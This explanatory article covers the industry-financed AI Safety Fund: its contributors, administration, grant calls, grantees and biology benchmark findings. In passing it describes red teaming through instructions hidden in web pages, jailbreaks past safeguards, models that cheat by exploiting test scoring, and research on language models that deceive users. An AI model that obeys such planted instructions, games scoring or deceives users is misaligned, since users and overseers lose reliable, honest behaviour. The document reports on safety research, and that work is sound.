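# The AI Safety Fund and Industry-Financed Grants for Independent Safety Research

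## What the AI Safety Fund is

The AI Safety Fund is a pool of a little over $10 million that pays researchers outside the large AI companies to study the dangers of the most capable AI models. Four of those companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it on 25 October 2023 with four philanthropic partners. The fund has since made two rounds of grants to universities, non-profit research groups and companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients and the second gave more than $5.2 million to 11. Many grantees study whether AI models could help people do harm with biology or computers.

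The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is the industry body behind the fund. The same four companies founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and representatives of the member companies make up its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

### Why the companies set it up

The companies gave two reasons for the fund in a joint launch statement, available as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The first was the pace of AI development. They wrote that industry had made significant advances in AI capabilities over the previous year and that new academic safety research was necessary to fill the gap. They did not say how large the gap was, but testing illustrates the problem. A test of a model's abilities is informative only while some models fail it. Once every new model passes, researchers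 need a harder test, and outside researchers with little money will struggle to write new ones as fast as the companies release models.

The other reason for the fund was a set of voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the American privacy group EPIC, lists all four of the Forum's founders among the seven. One commitment was to facilitate "third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities in their AI systems", as worded in *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023), a summary from the American standards institute ANSI. Eight more companies made voluntary commitments that September. In the launch statement, the Forum's members called the fund an important part of fulfilling the pledge, because it would give outsiders money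 to evaluate and understand their systems.

The fund supports the "discovery" half of the pledge better than the "reporting" half. Finding a flaw in a model takes skilled people and time, and a grant can pay for both. Reporting it requires someone at the company who receives the report and has to act on it, which a grant doesn't provide. The companies said in the same statement that they were developing a disclosure process for vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, but they described it as a way for AI labs to share information about what they had found.

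The companies said the fund would first pay for new model evaluations and red-teaming techniques (both explained below) aimed at potentially dangerous capabilities. This plan was narrower than the Forum's founding statement three months earlier, in which Anthropic (2023) and the other founders listed areas of safety research that included mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and scalable oversight (the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people struggle to check). The founders had also said they would initially emphasize a public library of evaluations and benchmarks, and the fund followed that emphasis.

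The Frontier Model Forum's first objective, set by its founders, was research that would "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, uses the same phrase in stating the fund's purpose. Outside researchers were therefore to carry out part of the industry body's own program from the start. This does not make their results any less reliable, but the companies had settled the general subject before any researcher applied.

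### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. In July 2023, the Forum's founders first defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excludes every model that already exists. Under the later definition in *Our mission*, which the Forum uses to decide on membership, a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on conventional benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model released in December 2026 would therefore have to outperform every model widely deployed since December 2025 or earlier, but it could be less capable than several newer ones.

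The fund's administrator wrote in the April 2024 notice that money would go only to projects on deployed models, meaning versions that a company has already released to users. This includes the model behind a public chatbot but excludes a successor that engineers are still testing inside the company. Any dangerous capability a grantee finds will therefore be in a product that people can already use. The finding may lead the company to strengthen its safeguards or to test the next model differently, but it comes too late to hold back the release.

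An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) measures how often models cheat by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that anyone who has it can use to compare models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a benchmark by SecureBio, one of the fund's grantees, with 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.

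Red teaming is deliberate probing of a model to find harmful capabilities or failures. A tester might hide a malicious instruction in a web page and watch whether an AI system that reads the page obeys it. Because the tester can change the attack after each response, red teaming can expose failures that nobody thought to put into a benchmark. This flexibility also makes two teams' results hard to compare. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It warned that without a common method, organizations may assess the same jailbreak differently.

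The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* (2024), a call for proposals, describes an uplift study as a comparison between people who work alone and people who have AI help with the same task. In a biological study that the Forum announced in June 2025, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio as co-funder, novices would attempt a laboratory procedure, some with an AI model and the rest with only the internet. Giving the comparison group internet access lets the study measure what the model adds to ordinary searching. Without it, the measured difference would also include help that a search engine could have given. A benchmark cannot show how much a model helps novices, because a model may answer expert questions well and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

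### The fund's course so far

Most of the exact dates below come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a running list of what the Forum has issued. The exception is the closure of the Meridian Institute, the non-profit consultancy that first administered the fund. The Forum's pages date the announcement to June 2025, but the institute's own notice is dated 12 May (Meridian Institute, 2025).

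| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the fund, with Meridian as administrator |
| 1 April 2024 | The Forum announces the start of the first round, for researchers whom the fund had approached itself |
| November 2024 | The fund names its first grantees and opens new calls |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces that it will close |
| Mid-2025 | The Forum begins to manage the fund directly |
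| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names 11 second-round grantees |
| August to September 2026 | The Forum's pages show two completed rounds and no third |

The last row shows the latest state on record as of December 2026. On 27 August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds and a plan to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that target urgent bottlenecks. As of 10 September, the Forum's list of publications had no news of the fund after the December 2025 grantee announcement, although the Forum had regularly published briefs on other subjects since then. This silence is only weak evidence that grantmaking had stopped, because the Forum could have given a small grant to a researcher it approached privately and announced it later, as the fund did in 2024.

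### Why an outsider's test might be believed

Developers know more about their models than outside researchers do, so an outsider's test is not necessarily more accurate. A developer's staff can examine versions that the public never sees, and they have far more computing power than a university group. When OpenAI gave money to a British research fund in February 2026, it described frontier developers as uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

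The argument for outside safety research is that a company reporting its model to be safe is also selling it, and decides which tests to run and which results to publish. If the model fails three of twenty tests and the company publishes only the seventeen passes, every figure in the report is true, but the report misleads readers. An outsider with no stake in sales has less reason to leave out the failures. Gray Swan makes a related complaint that much of the data from the labs' internal safety testing remains private.

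An outsider can also run the same test on the models of several competing companies. OpenAI could test Anthropic's models, and a rival is sometimes highly motivated to find problems, but readers would have good reason to question an unfavorable result. Outsiders may also ask different questions. OpenAI argued in 2026 that external teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap".

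All of this weakens when the company being tested is paying. Gray Swan, for example, conducts private evaluations for AI labs and also publishes a public tracker of model hazards. In a press release for a new product, the firm says that it funds the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control over the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It evidently expects readers to care who paid. Even so, the tracker is not fully independent of the AI industry, since Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells chips to that industry.

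The AI Safety Fund's grantees fall somewhere between company employees and self-funded outsiders. They work for other institutions, but their grants come from a pool of AI company and philanthropic money that the companies' own industry body has run since mid-2025. Whether their research can be independent of the companies it examines depends on who chooses the topics and grantees, and on whether anyone can withhold unwelcome results. Even if the research were fully independent, a little over $10 million spread across 23 grants might not be enough to make a difference.

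## Who paid for the fund and who has run it

Eight contributors provided the AI Safety Fund's initial funding of about $10 million. Four were the companies that founded the Forum, including OpenAI. In their launch statement, the companies named the other four as philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, endowed by a technology publisher; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, set up by a founder of Hewlett-Packard and his wife; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype.

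By April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had replaced Schmidt's name on the list of funders with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization he founded with his wife, Wendy. The rest of the list has stayed the same. Amazon and Meta are not on it, and in August 2026 the only member companies the Forum credited were still its founders. Companies that joined later pay dues to the Forum, but there is no sign that they have paid into the fund.

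### How much each contributor gave

The Forum and Meridian announced the fund's total but not how much came from each contributor, so the industry's share is unknown.

US tax filings give limited information about who paid for the fund. American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, that lists the domestic organizations to which they gave more than $5,000. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, filed by the company's non-profit parent, lists $1 million to Meridian Prime, the arm of the Meridian Institute that held the fund's money, and gives the purpose as "AI Safety Fund". Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile in a database of US non-profits, lists another $1 million for the same purpose from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

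At least $1 million therefore came from industry and at least $1 million from philanthropy, so industry's share could be anywhere from about 10% to about 90%. At least one contributor must have given more than $1 million, because eight gifts of that size would total only $8 million. That contributor could be OpenAI or Schmidt, since either may have made a second payment in another year.

Cause IQ also lists a $1 million grant to Meridian Prime from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate. The grant is listed as general support, and Founders Pledge is not among the fund's named contributors, so there is no good reason to count it toward the fund.

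The missing split between company and philanthropic money affects how to judge the companies' contribution. If the companies gave most of the money, they made a real, if small, payment for outside scrutiny. But if they gave $1 million each, philanthropists paid for more than half of a fund that the companies present as part of keeping their promise to the White House.

OpenAI's contribution came largely from its non-profit parent's savings, so it did not come from that year's product sales either. The non-profit took in only about $690,000 in 2024, nearly all of it investment income, and gave away $7.6 million. Its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14 million. The payment to Meridian Prime was the largest of the 22 grants that OpenAI listed, but the non-profit gave far more that year, about $4.9 million in total, to researchers through OpenAI's own Superalignment grants.

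### Investors among the philanthropists

Two of the four philanthropic partners, Tallinn and Schmidt, had invested in Anthropic, one of the four companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, worth $124 million, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. It did not say how much each man had invested, and either could have sold his shares before the fund began. Schmidt also ran Google from 2001 to 2011, and Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

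These ties make it harder to treat the philanthropic money as a counterweight to the industry's. To work out how much of the fund came from people with no stake in the companies, one would have to subtract Schmidt's and Tallinn's gifts as well as the companies' own, and only one of Schmidt's payments is on record. But the ties don't show that either man favored the companies. Tallinn has spent years warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic and helped to found two organizations that work on such risks, so he may have wanted strict tests of Anthropic's models even if they hurt his investment.

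### What the administrator did

The contributors paid into a pooled fund rather than paying researchers directly. In a pooled fund, one administrator holds several donors' money and grants it out under a single set of rules. The administrator publishes calls for proposals, organizes the review of applications, signs an agreement with each chosen institution and sends the money. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, for example, required applicants to confirm that they could sign the fund's grant agreement if they won. To a researcher, the administrator can look like the donor. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund awards* (2024), a notice to its researchers, for instance, listed Meridian Prime as the funder.

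The Forum could hardly have done this work itself in 2023, since it hired its executive director that October and its first other employee the following March, according to tax data republished by the website Siviq. It was also poorly suited to collecting charitable gifts because it is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, whereas Meridian Prime was a 501(c)(3) charity. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, and private foundations can give to most charities without the extra monitoring that US law requires when they fund other kinds of organization.

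The Forum's first tax return fits this arrangement, in which the fund's money did not pass through the Forum. For the year from July 2023 to June 2024, the Forum reported receiving $2 million in membership dues and no donations, and making no grants.

The Meridian Institute had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems, disaster risk and public health, often by bringing together groups that disagreed, but it was not an AI organization. It had experience managing other people's money because it also acted as a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages funds for projects without charitable status of their own. It looked partly to the companies for knowledge of AI. The institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) describes plans to draw on the "technical and operational expertise" of the Forum's members and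 to set up an advisory board with a range of perspectives.

Meridian Prime dates from 2022 and had handled very little money, but by October 2023 it was administering a fund of more than $10 million. According to Cause IQ, it filed the postcard version of Form 990 for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, which US tax rules allow only for organizations that normally take in $50,000 a year or less.

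The first round ran late. In April 2024, Meridian Prime expected to name the grantees in July. The Frontier Model Forum reported in August that the round was complete, but the names did not come out until November.

### Why Meridian closed

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it faced a financial crisis and would wind down. It blamed a shortage of new work and the funding environment for American non-profits. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said that recent policy shifts had hurt an organization already in financial difficulty, and that "we're out of runway". The institute planned to lay off most of its staff, move projects to other organizations where it could, and finish winding down by the end of September.

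Meridian did not say which policies it meant, but it had depended heavily on US government funding. The grant-search service Granted lists $29.7 million in federal awards to the institute from two agencies, compared with $17 million in grants from 19 foundations. Meridian also had little room to absorb a drop in revenue. Impala's *Meridian Institute*, a profile from another non-profit database, lists revenue of $38.1 million in the 2024 filing year, slightly less than the operating budget of $38.6 million.

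The closure notice does not connect the crisis to the AI Safety Fund. An administrator generally cannot spend donors' grant money on its own payroll, so it can run out of money while holding millions for research. For the same reason, the fund did not necessarily lose its money when Meridian collapsed. But the collapse left no one to manage the fund while applicants to the second round, which had closed in January, were still waiting for decisions.

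### The transfer to the Forum

The AI Safety Fund announced in a notice on its website, available in an unofficial copy, that the Frontier Model Forum would take over its management. The fund gave the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as a reason, and said the Forum could also align research spending with emerging safety priorities. Farther down the same page, the fund still described itself as "independently administered by Meridian". It was replacing an administrator whose merits had included distance from the companies with one chosen partly for its closeness to them, which clearly affects the fund's independence. The fund did not say whether it had approached another charity first.

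Neither organization gave an exact date for the handover. The Frontier Model Forum dates Meridian's announcement to June 2025, but that may instead be when the Forum took over. On 13 June the Forum was already presenting two of the fund's biology benchmarks as work it had supported "through its work with the AI Safety Fund". Researchers had completed both earlier that year, probably with grants made while Meridian ran the fund.

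Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Meridian said in its notices whether any of the fund's staff moved to the Forum or whether the advisory committee continued. While Meridian ran the fund, the Forum referred readers to the fund's separate website for more information and invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds. By August 2026, the Forum's own page included neither the referral nor the invitation.

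The second round finished under the new management. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, says the 11 projects came through a rigorous review of more than 100 proposals. It does not say whether Meridian had chosen them before it closed.

### Where the money went

The figures for the two rounds in the Forum's annual report add up to most of the original pool, but the rest of the accounts are incomplete.

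| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Initial contributions | Over $10 million |
| First round, 12 recipients | $4 million |
| Second round, 11 recipients | More than $5.2 million |
| Meridian's and the Forum's administration costs | No published figure |
| Remainder | No published figure |

The two rounds add up to at least $9.2 million. If the pool was exactly $10 million, at most $800,000 was left before administrative costs, and an 8% charge for staff, lawyers and reviewers would have used all of it. Yet in December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that some money remained. Either the contributors gave noticeably more than $10 million, or administration was cheap, or somebody paid for it separately. Interest on the unspent money may also have helped.

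Meridian Prime's tax return for the 2024 filing year gives a rough check on the fund's size. Impala lists revenue of $13.1 million, and Granted's *Meridian Prime Inc* lists the same revenue and total assets of $13.2 million. Most of this was probably the fund's money, since the organization had been almost inactive before. The $13.1 million is not a reliable figure for the fund's size, though, because some of it may have been for other projects. Impala also lists the Rockefeller Foundation and the New Tamarind Foundation among Meridian Prime's recent donors, and neither is a named contributor to the fund.

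The return is even less useful for working out spending. Impala puts Meridian Prime's operating budget for the year at about $1.9 million, less than half the cost of the first round alone. If that figure includes grants, Meridian Prime must have booked most of the first round in a different year. The figure would also include the organization's spending on staff and other work, and Impala's summary does not separate these costs.

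The Forum said that it now manages the fund directly, but it did not say whether the money moved into its own bank accounts or stayed with a charity. If the Forum now holds the money, its tax returns for the years after June 2024 should show donations received and grants paid. Its first return showed zero for both.

The Forum plans only narrowly scoped projects with the remaining $800,000, possibly because that is too little for a third open competition on the scale of the second. Grants in the second round averaged a little over $470,000, so the money would cover one grant of that size and most of another.

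A larger program would need new donors. The companies called the $10 million "initial funding" in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Almost three years later, in August 2026, the Forum still described the fund as a $10 million-plus initiative and listed no new contributor.

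## How the fund chose its topics and projects

The AI Safety Fund invited its first grantees and chose its second group through an open competition, though it had planned to begin with a competition. The day after the launch in October 2023, the Meridian Institute wrote that the fund would call for proposals within the next few months. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, also promised a formal call early in 2024. The first open call came on 18 November 2024, almost 13 months after the launch. Meridian Prime gave no reason for the change when it announced the invited round.

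### The invited round

The Frontier Model Forum published Meridian Prime's notice of the first round in April 2024. The round would fund "solicited grantees", meaning researchers the fund had approached, to develop new ways of evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The notice listed evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks as examples. The invited researchers probably still had to write proposals, since the Forum reported in August that the fund had recently solicited "an initial round of proposals".

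An administrator who already knows which groups can do the work can invite them without having to advertise, answer questions from strangers or turn down dozens of applicants. Inviting them should also be faster, although in this case seven months passed between the notice and the publication of the grantees' names.

The disadvantage is that researchers unknown to the administrator cannot compete, however good their ideas. Outsiders also can't compare the winners with the people the fund passed over. Meridian Prime did not explain in its notice how it had found its candidates or who had chosen among them. It mentioned an advisory committee only as a source of guidance on further ways to share the funded work. Researchers could use an online form to comment on the fund's research agenda or ask about taking part.

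The fund named its first grantees in November 2024. The Frontier Model Forum did not repeat the list when it announced the second group a year later. Two of the 12 first-round grantees were almost certainly SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and a company called Nemesys Insights. They produced the two finished biology benchmarks that the Forum presented in June 2025. Applications for the second round had closed only that January, which left too little time to select, fund and finish the projects.

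The first round's $4 million averaged about $333,000 per recipient, less than the smallest grant the fund planned to make in the biology and cybersecurity competitions that followed.

### The three open calls

The open round consisted of three calls with separate subjects but similar rules.

| Call | Open for proposals | Budget per project | Models or tools that projects could study |
|---|---|---|---|
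| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | Frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools such as biological design tools |
| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |
| AI agents and synthetic media | 16 December 2024 to 31 January 2025 | Up to $500,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

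Projects could last up to one year. Universities, non-profits, independent researchers and what the fund called "for-profit mission-driven entities" could all apply. The research priorities in each call were examples, and the fund welcomed other proposals on the same general subject. It also asked applicants for permission to show strong proposals to other philanthropists, who could then fund those it rejected.

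The AI Safety Fund initially aimed to support a combined 8 to 10 projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity, and said it might support more if the proposals were good enough. Eight projects at the minimum budget would have cost $2.8 million, and ten at the maximum would have cost $6 million. The fund had only about $6 million of its original $10 million left after the first round, so it could not have paid for both ten projects at the maximum budget and the agent projects.

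Applicants had 63 days to respond to the first two calls, but could submit questions only in the first seven. UC Santa Cruz sent the opportunity to its researchers on 4 December, nine days after the question period had ended. That left them 47 days, including the winter holidays, and the university wanted its own paperwork before the fund's deadline. The agent call was open for 46 days over the same holidays, and the fund warned applicants to expect slow replies. This schedule suits groups that already have a project in mind and staff who write grant applications. It is harder for small teams new to the subject, though the fund said it was open to them.

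### What the fund wanted to know about biology

The biosecurity call listed six priorities. Four concerned the danger from large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The fund wanted to know whether such a model could help someone hide the production of a biological weapon, do harmful research, or get around the controls on dangerous pathogens. It also wanted to know whether a language model could make biological design tools more useful to an attacker. These tools are AI programs that help scientists design proteins and other biological material.

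The remaining two priorities concerned protection. One was "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model. The other was making open-weight models resistant to tampering. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards.

In an unlearning project of the kind the fund wanted, researchers might train an open-weight model until it fails questions about a dangerous topic but still does well on ordinary biology. They would then try to recover the correct answers by rewording the questions and by briefly retraining the model on related material. If the answers come back after a little retraining, the knowledge was still in the weights and the researchers had only made it harder to reach. The fund warned in the call that existing methods typically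 fail in this way, and it asked for methods that would survive both kinds of attack.

### What it wanted to know about cybersecurity

The AI Safety Fund listed four priorities for cybersecurity. It wanted realistic tests of whether models can find and exploit new software weaknesses, automate multi-step attacks, or adapt existing attack code. It also wanted uplift studies, better methods for forecasting how AI will change the number and cost of attacks, and tests of attacks that deceive people, such as phishing emails. Researchers were to design the deception tests with experts in psychology and behavioral science, and to cover images and video as well as text.

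The fund was particularly demanding about uplift studies. It asked for strong comparison groups and for participants with the relevant backgrounds and skill levels, because results from computer science students may not apply well to professional criminals. An eligible study might ask four groups to break into the same simulated network, one with an AI model, one with internet access, one with ordinary security software and one with an expert coach. If the AI group did better than the internet group but no better than the coached group, the researchers could conclude that the model was about as useful as expert help on that task.

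### What it wanted to know about AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision, for example by operating a web browser or writing and running code. The call on this subject, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on agent verification and evaluation, had five priorities:

- ways to give an agent a secure identity, so that others can tell which agent they are dealing with and whether someone has altered it
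- records of what agents do inside an organization, and checks that their actions are legitimate
- tests for unexpected behavior, including how an agent reacts to new situations and whether its behavior stays stable over time
- methods of supervision that still work as agents become more autonomous, including the use of AI systems to watch other AI systems
- tests of techniques for showing where images, audio, video and text came from

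The last item accounts for the "synthetic media" part of the call. An eligible project might test watermarks, hidden signals that a developer builds into AI-generated content. The researchers would watermark several thousand images, then crop, compress and edit them, and count how many watermarks a detector could still find. They could also try to add a false watermark to a genuine photograph. If a watermark survives cropping but is easy to forge, people could use it to pass off real evidence as fake.

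The three calls differed in how much researchers would have to build. In April 2024, Meridian Prime had said that future open rounds would prioritize identifying risks, assessing ways to deal with them, and putting protections in place. The cybersecurity call was almost entirely about measuring or predicting risk, and none of its four priorities was developing a new defense. Much more of the agent call was about building things, such as identity systems and tools for detecting tampering.

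The biosecurity and agent calls also came with short reading lists, which included work by Anthropic and OpenAI. The biosecurity list had a paper on language models that deceive their users, written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety group that later won a grant. It is not surprising in a small field that the fund recommended work by people it later paid, but the lists gave applicants a good idea of the kind of research it already valued.

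### How evaluators were to judge proposals

The fund gave its evaluators the same eight criteria for all three calls. Several are standard for research grants. For impact, evaluators considered whether the results could improve safety measures in practice. For feasibility, a project needed a timeline with clear milestones and a plan for likely problems. For relevance, it had to apply directly to frontier models and take account of earlier research.

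The technical qualifications criterion covered degrees, publications and previous work in AI safety and the subject of the call. Applicants without a track record could still win a grant if their project was "particularly well-scoped and promising", and the fund suggested that they name experienced advisers. The equity criterion required applicants to explain how their project would advance equity and diversity in the research community, especially for underserved populations.

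The fund wanted a plan for "peer review," which here meant getting comments from other researchers during the project and having them check the findings, rather than the usual judging of a paper or application by experts. This kind of review is especially useful for a benchmark, because users may mistake errors in its answer key for errors by the model. If the key is wrong on 30 of 300 questions, a model that answers all 300 correctly will score 90%.

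The last two criteria, ethics and accessibility, can conflict. For accessibility, the fund preferred that researchers release their work under open-source licenses, and applicants who wanted to limit access had to justify it. For ethics, applicants had to explain how they would protect sensitive data and what they would do if they unexpectedly discovered something dangerous. They also had to avoid misleading collaborators, such as commercial laboratories that might unknowingly carry out part of a test.

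Publishing detailed test questions about making a virus more dangerous lets other scientists check the work, but it also gives a malicious reader a list of the problems to solve. AI developers may also collect the questions in their training data, and a high score could then reflect memorization rather than ability. The fund set no general rule for such cases. Each applicant proposed how to balance these risks against the benefits of publishing, and the evaluators judged the proposal. Caution can delay publication, as with Nemesys's benchmark, which in June 2025 was still waiting for an information hazard review, a check on whether a finding could help someone cause harm.

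In its calls, the fund did not state the weight of each criterion or name the evaluators. An applicant could not tell, for example, whether a distinguished record would make up for a vague publication plan. The Forum announced only the winners, so outsiders can't work out which criteria decided the competition.

### The rule on deployed models

The fund's 2024 notice limited the first round to research on deployed versions of frontier models. The cybersecurity and agent calls were slightly looser, requiring projects to focus on "frontier AI models and their deployed versions". A strict reading might allow some work on an unreleased model, but few outside researchers could get access to one.

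Deployed models are easier for outsiders to study because they can usually buy access as ordinary customers do. They don't have to persuade a company to let them in, and the company has less opportunity to influence the test. They also test the model with the safeguards that real users encounter, which makes a good result harder to interpret. If a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, the researcher learns that the safeguard worked on that occasion but not whether the model could answer without it. If it could, someone who gets around the safeguard may still obtain the answer.

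The biosecurity call was worded more broadly to include biological design tools. A program that only designs proteins is not a general-purpose model, so it cannot be a frontier model under the Forum's definition, however powerful it is. The fund therefore accepted projects on frontier models, their applications or "relevant tools". But it kept the relevance criterion, which required research to apply directly to frontier models. As a result, a proposal about a protein-design tool alone was eligible but risked a poor score. It was safer to study a language model that runs such a tool or helps a person use it, a combination the fund had listed as a priority.

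The two biosecurity priorities on protection fit the focus on frontier models less well. Researchers need a model's weights to test most unlearning methods, and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not open-weight. An outside team would probably have had to work on a less capable open model and hope that its method also worked on the larger ones.

### Who won

In an announcement dated 11 December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum named 11 second-round grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals across the three calls, for a success rate below 11%. The Forum put the total at more than $5 million in the announcement and at $5.2 million in its annual report. The second figure gives a mean of about $473,000 per grant, roughly 40% more than in the first round. The Forum did not announce individual grant sizes.

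It also did not say which call each project had answered, so the fields in the table below are judgments based on the project titles and the grantees' usual work. Some projects could fit two calls.

| Grantee | Round | Field | Type of organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | First | Biology | Independent research organization |
| Nemesys Insights | First | Biology | Company |
| Ten others, named in November 2024 | First | Evaluation methods | Not listed in the Forum's later announcement |
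| California Institute of Technology | Second | Biology | University |
| Faculty AI | Second | Biology | Company |
| FutureHouse | Second | Biology | Independent research organization |
| SecureBio | Second | Biology and AI agents | Independent research organization |
| Morgan State University | Second | Cybersecurity | University |
| Nemesys Insights | Second | Cybersecurity | Company |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Second | Cybersecurity and AI agents | University |
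| Apollo Research | Second | AI agents | Independent research organization |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Second | AI agents | Independent research organization |
| University of Toronto | Second | AI agents | University |
| FAR.AI | Second | Language model safety, call unclear | Independent research organization |

On this count, biology and cybersecurity received seven grants, or eight if FAR.AI applied under one of those calls. The fund had aimed for eight to ten, so it either just reached or narrowly missed its target. It had more than 100 proposals to choose from, so the shortage was probably not of applicants but of money or of proposals it considered good enough.

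None of the 11 titles mentions phishing, forecasting, or ways to authenticate media such as watermarks, though the fund had listed all three as priorities. A title can't fully describe a year of research, so one of the projects may cover these subjects in part. But the fund evidently did not set aside a grant for each priority.

Universities won four of the 11 grants, independent research organizations five, and companies two. All three types of applicant were eligible, but the Forum did not publish how many applications came from each. If universities submitted most of the 100-odd proposals, their success rate was lower than that of the other applicants, but if they submitted a third, it was about the same.

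SecureBio and Nemesys, which almost certainly received money in the invited round, later won grants in open competition, and other first-round grantees may have done so too. They had an advantage because the fund could examine recent work it had already paid for. They may have won simply because they were good at the work, but an invitation in 2024 may also have helped a group win later, even if the evaluators treated every proposal fairly.

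### The wait for an announcement

The announcement came more than ten months after the application deadlines, 325 days for the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls and 314 days for the agent call. The British government's AI Security Institute promised decisions within 12 weeks of submission for its own grant program, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. Those grants were smaller, at up to £200,000, and may have needed less review. On the same timetable, the fund's biosecurity and cybersecurity applicants would have heard back by mid-April 2025, before Meridian announced its closure.

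The Forum wrote in December that the grantees "have received" the money, so at least some payments probably came before the announcement. It gave no dates for the decisions or payments, so the projects could have begun in the spring of 2025, before Meridian's collapse, or only late in the year.

The companies released new models throughout the period, so an applicant who had planned in January 2025 to test the best models available would have had to change the plan several times before the announcement. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude Opus 4 in May and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and Gemini 3 Pro in November, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

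The 12-month margin in the Forum's definition of a frontier model lets researchers use some models that are no longer the newest. A team that started work in December 2025 could probably still have counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a frontier model, but not by the end of a one-year project, because the comparison would then include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Delays harm some types of project more than others. A team with a finished benchmark can run it on a new model in a few days, if the questions are still hard enough. An uplift study takes much longer to update, because the researchers have to recruit new participants and repeat the experiment with the new model.

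## The biological-risk research and what it found

Most of the fund's biology grants concern whether an AI model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work that they couldn't manage alone. The first round produced two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. The Forum also co-financed a laboratory trial with 153 novices, probably with money from outside the fund. A leading model outscored nearly all the experts on the virology benchmark. But in the laboratory trial, novices who could use that model and several others finished the work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

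### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test together and published it in April 2025. The center's newsletter *AISN 52 an expert virology benchmark* describes it as a test of how well an AI system can troubleshoot complex laboratory work with viruses, which means working out why an experiment failed. If a scientist's cells keep dying, for example, the cause could be contamination, a spoiled ingredient or careless handling. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, success in science often depends on practical experience and on knowledge that is hard to find in writing.

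Experts wrote and validated the 322 questions, which combine text with images. These include original photographs and pictures taken through a microscope. An original image is less likely than a textbook image to be in a model's training data, so the model has to interpret what the image shows.

The questions are very hard. Even on questions from their own specialties, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and it outscored 94% of the individual experts on the questions in their own fields. The experts' low average doesn't mean that virologists get most of their real experiments wrong, because in a laboratory they can ask a colleague or repeat a step, and few of their everyday problems are as difficult as these questions.

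Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts. Stronger models have come out since April 2025, so these figures don't reflect the best models now available.

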